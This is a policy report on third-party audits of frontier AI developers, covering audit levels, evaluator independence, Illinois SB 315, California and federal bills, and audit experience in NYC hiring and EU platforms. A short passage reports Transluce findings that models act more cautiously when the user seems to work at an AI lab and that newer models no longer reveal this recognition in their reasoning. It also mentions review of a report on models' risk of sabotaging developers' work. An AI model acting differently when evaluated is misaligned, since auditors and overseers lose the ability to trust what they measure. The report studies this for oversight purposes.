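A level 3 auditor can compare the developer's total computing use with its list of models, and finds that they don't match. The difference comes from a version that the company trained further for its own security team. It has no filters, 200 employees can use it, and it solves 31 of the 50 tasks. The narrower claim about the product is still true. But a thief or a disgruntled employee could do serious damage with the internal version, so the auditor must next find out how well the company guards it. If the monitoring is sound, the auditor can also report that the company has no other undisclosed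 training runs above an agreed size.

Every sentence in the level 1 report was accurate, but a customer who took it as a verdict on the company would have been badly misled. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state its level, its scope and anything the auditor could not examine.

### Who tests whose models

Until recently, outside evaluators rarely had access to a frontier model more than a few weeks before launch, and sometimes had only days to test it. Developers negotiated each contract separately and kept the terms confidential, including who could publish what. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had issued an initial statement of best practices.

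Some of these assessments were still useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. METR also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and tried to extend its assessment to later models, but for that part it drew on private statements from OpenAI about its plans.

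The most in-depth of these pilots gave evaluators limited documents, one staff interview, the model's written reasoning, and versions of the model without refusal training. For some facts, the evaluators had only the company's private assurance. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or a model's inner workings.

Outside evaluators' access improved in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Amodei proposed letting them work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six-member team has company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

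OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

| Developer | Outside assessors | What is known of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | METR publishes its risk assessments. Anthropic may redact sensitive details, but not a finding because it is unfavourable. |
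| OpenAI | Four, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire | A first phase, with less access than employees have, according to Mowshowitz. |
| Google DeepMind | Usually unnamed (January 2026) | Little public detail. |
| Meta, Mistral and xAI | Varied (January 2026) | Less consistent than at Anthropic and OpenAI. |
| Chinese developers | No known testing by outsiders before release (January 2026) | None known. |

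The White House has also asked for outside checks. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, so some auditors may start work before they have many standards to audit against.

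### Auditors who depend on the company

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. Besides Enron, they cite Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as a case of an auditor relying too heavily on a large client.

Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on the audit's result, a strict separation between auditing and consulting, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and an audit firm should avoid relying on any one client for much of its income. Other fields typically limit a single client's share of income to 10 or 15 per cent, which would be hard to meet in an industry with so few clients. A firm that worked equally for only the six companies in the accord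 would earn about 17 per cent of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest it would be better if someone other than the audited company paid for the audit. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these models works, so Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them. They call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for companies to hire their own auditors.

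An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to the next model. Working inside the company may make this worse. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls such arrangements "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, likewise expects auditors to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Yet he thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. He also objects to Anthropic's right to redact.

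Auditors can't easily have that access without forming those friendships. American regulators already place inspectors inside large banks and nuclear power plants, and Brundage and colleagues see this as a possible model for higher assurance levels. METR published its doubts about the early-warning threshold in its November review of Anthropic's risk report. This is mildly encouraging, but one review can't show what METR would do if it found something that threatened a launch.

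Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked several evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Even an evaluator that is completely independent of developers therefore might not have everyone's trust.

### Few auditors and no agreed standard

In January 2026, only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had between 15 and 20, and Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. If METR is still about that size, the six people at Anthropic make up roughly an eighth to a quarter of its staff. METR has now also agreed to assess OpenAI.

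Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff and experience of auditing organisations, and academics could work part-time. Former employees of AI companies have some of the most useful knowledge, but they often own shares in their old employer. Brundage and colleagues would let them do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings and work under a lead auditor with no stake in the company.

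This should work for the lower levels. It would be harder to meet Chiodo's demand that an audit team have an expert for every role on the development team, because those experts can usually earn far more as developers.

There is also no detailed, widely accepted standard for what an auditor should find acceptable. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It covers how evaluators work, including their independence and what they disclose about access and limits on publication, but not how safe a model has to be. Developers' own promises are often too vague to serve as a standard, because an auditor can't verify a claim that would be true whatever the company did.

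The accord has the same weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

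Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a practical way to begin. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and publish the outcome, which requires the developer to make definite claims first.

In the longer term, Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to inspect auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones, like the board that Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies. To avoid box-ticking, the AI body would set stable goals and let testing methods change. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. However, too much freedom in choosing tests would let companies shop around for a lenient auditor.

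### Trade secrets and changing models

Financial auditing is the best evidence that companies can safely show outsiders their secrets. Brundage and colleagues also point to mergers, in which a separate team studies confidential documents in a closed room and reports only what the buyer needs to know. AI auditors could work similarly, using monitored company computers, with different people seeing different secrets. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

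Software may eventually reduce the need to share secrets. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that lets evaluators test a model without seeing it and keeps the tests hidden from the developer. So far they have used it only on small models that weren't sold commercially.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check to how fast its subject changes, so that audits stay current. Auditors would study governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Software would monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and would lapse or be downgraded if one of them changed.

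The plan is sensible, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to invalidate a finding. If every small update counted, auditors would never finish. But a developer could make many minor changes that together matter a great deal.

Models may also act differently when an evaluator is watching. In August, Krywko reports, the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will eventually have to guard against deception by models as well as by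 companies, but financial auditors, their main example, have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

### Getting every developer to take part

Careless companies may opt out of voluntary audits. Brundage and colleagues expect some pressure to take part from customers, investors and insurers, who could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. They also want governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive work such as health care or defence.

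None of this would much influence a developer that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has given little priority to releasing products, so it has few customers who could insist on an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore think governments may have to make audits compulsory, and Illinois has since passed a law requiring outside evaluation.

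## Illinois's audit requirement and the bills that followed

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits start in 2028, so there are no results yet, but the law already sets out what auditors must check. Bills in Congress and the California legislature would have outsiders check more.

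### What SB 315 requires

Much of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's SB 53. It has the same thresholds (10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer) and requires a safety framework on the same ten subjects. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

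From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party to audit it every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result.

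These independence rules are looser than the ones Brundage and colleagues propose. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest", stop an auditor from selling consulting to the same client, or limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client. The report must disclose any conflict of interest on the audit team, but the law doesn't expressly bar the person with the conflict from working on the audit.

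The access rules are stronger. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend how to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance. The lead auditor signs the report.

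Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those grounds permit. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the audit clause entitles them only to a redacted version. This is a weakness because the officials who enforce the law may not see the most important passages unless they obtain them another way, such as through a lawsuit.

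Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a level 2 audit costs at least as much as the maximum first penalty, so a developer might save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. An unfavourable report carries no penalty of its own, but the attorney general could use it as evidence of a violation.

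California has no routine check on whether developers follow their frameworks, but its attorney general will be able to read the Illinois audit reports on developers' websites. If a developer uses the same framework in both states, an auditor's finding that it broke a promise could help California bring its own case.

### Compliance with a weak framework

The annual audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and transparency. It does not cover some of the act's other duties.

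| Duty | Does the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Only as far as the framework makes promises about it |
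| Let safety staff raise concerns without retaliation | Only as far as the framework makes promises about it |
| Keep catastrophic risk below an acceptable level | SB 315 contains no such duty |

The auditor therefore checks only whether a company did what it promised. Like SB 53, the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise on any of the ten subjects.

Suppose two developers each release eight models in a year. Developer A has promised to have outsiders test every model before release, but tests only seven that way. Developer B has promised to consider outside testing case by case, and has outsiders test none. The auditor must report A's missed test if it is a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. The auditor can ask B for evidence that it did consider the question eight times. If B has the evidence, its report will be clean, even though its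 models had less testing. (Both developers are fictional.)

ARI made a similar objection to SB 53 before Illinois acted. It said the law needed a way to verify companies' commitments and a minimum level for those commitments. Under SB 53, it argued, a company could declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". SB 315 adds verification but sets no minimum. It may even encourage companies to promise less, because routine audits increase the chance that the state will catch a company breaking an ambitious promise.

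A company can also weaken its commitments. As in California, it must publish and justify any material change to its framework, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Auditors would then assess the company against the weaker version.

A compliance audit is still useful. The fictional developer that counted refusals as wrong answers had changed its scoring without telling its risk team, and an assessment of internal controls might well uncover that. Compliance audits are also feasible now, whereas auditors have no agreed standard for judging whether a framework is adequate. But a buyer or journalist would be wrong to read "substantially complied" as "safe", and SB 315 doesn't require the report to include a warning about this.

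The audits offer little to people who are harmed. SB 315 creates no new right to sue, although it leaves existing rights under other laws intact. It requires the state to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but officials can choose whether to review those reports, while they must review the ones developers submit.

### California's missing audit clause

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, so auditors could have checked them against a legal duty and not just their own promises.

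Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His stated objection was more to how the bill selected models for regulation than to its audits. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

The audit clause returned in July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the new text as building on the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's working group. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed a draft that put off the first audits until 2030. Legislators removed the clause before passing SB 53 in September.

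In 2026 California started regulating auditors instead. The legislature approved SB 813 and AB 1405 in August, and Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria the state can use to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

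Neither California law requires a frontier developer to have an audit, so the state will have rules only for the auditors themselves. Illinois requires audits but has few rules for auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she sees the California laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She added that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

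An earlier version of AB 1405, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analyses, made exceptions to auditors' duty of confidentiality, including for subpoenas, official inquiries by regulators and peer review of the auditor's work. Such exceptions matter because an auditor bound to silence could do little about a serious danger that the client chose to ignore.

### Evaluators chosen by the state

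After signing the two laws, Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators to work inside the most advanced developers, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, also reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

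The first bill to take up the idea came on 7 December, the opening day of the new legislative session. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which she calls the ASSURE Act. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists the main changes to SB 53:

- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
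- Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Reportable incidents would include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. The deadline would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about it.

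State assignment would stop developers from picking lenient evaluators, a problem that Illinois leaves open. Evaluators who spend months with the same staff might still grow close to them, as Edwards and Chiodo warn, so the state would probably need to rotate the evaluators.

AB 1 would also define large developers by spending instead of revenue, covering those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would close a gap in the existing state laws. A laboratory with nothing to sell, as Safe Superintelligence has largely been, could train a very dangerous model and never reach $500 million in revenue, so Illinois would never require it to be audited. AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

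A companion bill, SB 27 from Senator Josh Becker, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state could then limit the share that goes to frontier research. The figures would give auditors precise claims to test, which many safety frameworks don't. But SB 27 is also much more contentious than the other bill, because the state could use it to slow development directly.

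Both bills are at the very start of the legislative process, but they have strong backing for that stage. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of both, and Mowshowitz reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. California's last two attempts at compulsory audits also looked promising, but neither became law.

### The federal bill that OpenAI backed

The FRONTIER Act would create a national audit requirement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

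The bill's requirements depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI development. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks, much as in Illinois. For very large developers, licensed verification organisations would also assess, on a continuing basis, whether the frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

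SB 315 lacks this second check. Developer B, which promises to consider outside testing case by case, could pass the first check and fail the second. The result would depend on how the government licensed verifiers and what it told them to count as adequate. With little guidance, verifiers might reach very different conclusions about similar frameworks, and developers would have reason to look for a lenient one.

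The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, far more than under any of the state laws.

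On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. It was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI backed only parts of the bill, so its endorsement may not cover the emergency powers.

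The FRONTIER Act has since made little progress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the Act hasn't passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Federal access before release

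President Trump took a different approach in June 2026, signing an executive order to establish voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Mollenkamp reported. The order called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

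Companies may feel they have little choice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Thirty days with a finished model may be enough for officials to find dangerous abilities, but they would learn little about how the company makes decisions or what it runs internally. The public learns even less. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). An Illinois audit will give government less power over releases than the framework does, but it will produce a document that anyone can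 read.

### Whether Congress will override the states

By early December 2026, no federal law had displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, but two proposals would displace them at least in part.

The broader one is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte, Trahan and four others published in June. It would block state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that this could override the three frontier laws but leave in place laws of general applicability and rules on what happens after a model's release. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by December, according to Newsweek.

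The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its effect on existing laws is unclear, though its sponsors talk of a single national standard. The summary from Trahan's office describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The ban would most obviously apply to AB 1 and SB 27. SB 315 is already law, but its audits haven't begun, so a developer might argue that they count as new. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the bill more broadly and says it would displace the existing state rules too.

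SB 315 has a less drastic way to avoid duplication. The Illinois agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict on incident reporting, addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and requires equivalent outside audits. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as breaking Illinois law. If Congress passed strong audit rules without preemption, developers could avoid being audited twice, and Illinois would keep its power to enforce.

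### Who wants compulsory audits

Supporters mostly argue that disclosure without verification is too easy to evade. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, wanted safeguards in place before "a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says California must act because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

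OpenAI supported both California laws but would prefer Congress to require the assessments. A national rule would spare it several overlapping audits. If Congress overrode the states, OpenAI could also avoid AB 1, so its preference has a commercial reason as well as a practical one. Some of its employees have gone further than the company, and Mowshowitz lists two who have personally welcomed both AB 1 and SB 27.

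Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the campaign group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency all had concerns about SB 315 while it was in the legislature. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators responded by clarifying auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. These changes seem reasonable, since auditors need clear terms to do the job, although the delay leaves developers unaudited for another year. Amodei has since called for a law requiring audits.

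The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405. It argued that California was creating its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to fragmentation. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' frontier laws similar enough to be a de facto national standard, so the fear of conflicting rules looks exaggerated for disclosure. It is more plausible for audits, because an audit firm could meet Illinois's test of competence and still need to be on California's register to do similar work there.

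The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour oppose the federal Great American AI Act. Preemption is one reason agreement is difficult. Companies that want a single rulebook need Congress to override state laws, but many people who want strict audits don't trust Congress to replace the state rules it would remove.

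## What compulsory audits achieved in New York City hiring and on online platforms

Illinois's SB 315 will produce no audit results before 2028, but two older laws already have. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms have published yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act since late 2024. Neither law is about catastrophic risk, but both, like SB 315, let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, so their results give some idea of how compulsory audits work under that arrangement.

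### How New York City's bias audit works

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias in the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates about the tool and list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The law places these duties on employers, who are usually deployers, and none on the companies that build the software.

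The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars anyone from auditing a tool if they helped build or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. It requires the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its candidates the tool lets through. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest rate among the groups to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

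One of the city's own examples is a tool that screens résumés. The table shows four of its groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Black applicants get through the screen at 84 per cent of the white rate (43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84). The auditor compares men with women, then racial and ethnic groups with each other, then combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

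American employment lawyers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example is for the 17 Native American women, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. Because ratios for such small groups are unreliable, the auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically sound, but it means the audit may not report ratios for the smallest minorities. The summary must still give an omitted group's size and selection rate.

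Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have detected the recruiter's software that wrongly rejected disabled applicants.

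### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit.

The best early evidence comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, the researchers had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in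 New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have thought the law did not cover theirs, and some may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Others may have been hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

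The audits that employers published look suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, for reasons not known outside the company.

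Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The city's penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so the employers whose tools most needed attention had a financial reason not to publish.

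One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, which is some evidence that the law changed behaviour. Nobody has to measure the bias of the human recruiters who replaced the software, so it is unknown whether the employer's applicants are better off.

### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 had been "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

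Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies were on the list because they had published something. The true rate of problems among New York employers could be higher or lower, but a company that published nothing was unlikely to get even this superficial check.

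The agency mostly waited for complaints and received few. One reason is that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The agency also seldom asked the city's technology office for help in judging tools and audits, although it could have.

In its reply, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, although these changes were the most likely to show how many employers were ignoring the law.

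The agency has since gained money, staff and a new research division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. With more resources, the agency has less excuse to wait for complaints, though its investigators are also needed for work on pricing and subscriptions.

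Other legislators have not been eager to copy Local Law 144's bias audit. Connecticut based part of a new law on Local Law 144, but from October 2027 it will require notices to applicants and employees, not bias audits, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in covered employment decisions, so an employer there cannot defend a biased tool by pointing out that it published its audit figures.

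### How the EU's platform audits work

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). The European Commission designates these services by name, so the companies that must have an audit are publicly known.

Article 37 requires each designated service to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service complies with the act's duties and with any codes of conduct it has joined. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes the standard for this check as "a reasonable level of assurance". The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the article's text as reprinted in *Auditing Recommender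 Systems* (2023). The company then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report with its response, and must publish that report within three months of receiving the audit. It may refuse a recommendation, but must give reasons and describe any alternative measures.

The overall results look harsh. The 2024 figures below come from Compact's *From regulation to reality*, and the 2025 figures from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

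| Round | Services with a published audit | Negative overall | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 18 | Wikipedia |
| 2025 | 21 | 19 | Stripchat (positive), Snapchat (positive with comments) |
| 2026 | Still incomplete on 1 December | No total yet | No total yet |

However, a service gets a negative overall opinion if it fails a single duty, so the totals are a poor measure of how badly any service did. In 2025, services most often failed the duty to notify people promptly of decisions on content they had reported and tell them how to challenge those decisions. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, counted negative conclusions on this duty in 43 per cent of reports and found that the main problem areas were the same as the year before.

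Auditors were much more lenient about the act's most important requirement, that platforms identify and reduce "systemic" risks such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from 2024 and found that most conclusions on these duties were positive, with or without comments. Only X received any negative conclusions. Auditors mainly checked that a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk it identified with a response.

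A platform must, for instance, carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when to do this. But they left the companies to decide what "critical" means, so they could not say that a particular feature should have had an assessment.

### One platform, two auditors

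EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in 2024. They belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which advised auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. The coalition reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Auditors may also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no opinion on systemic risk that year.

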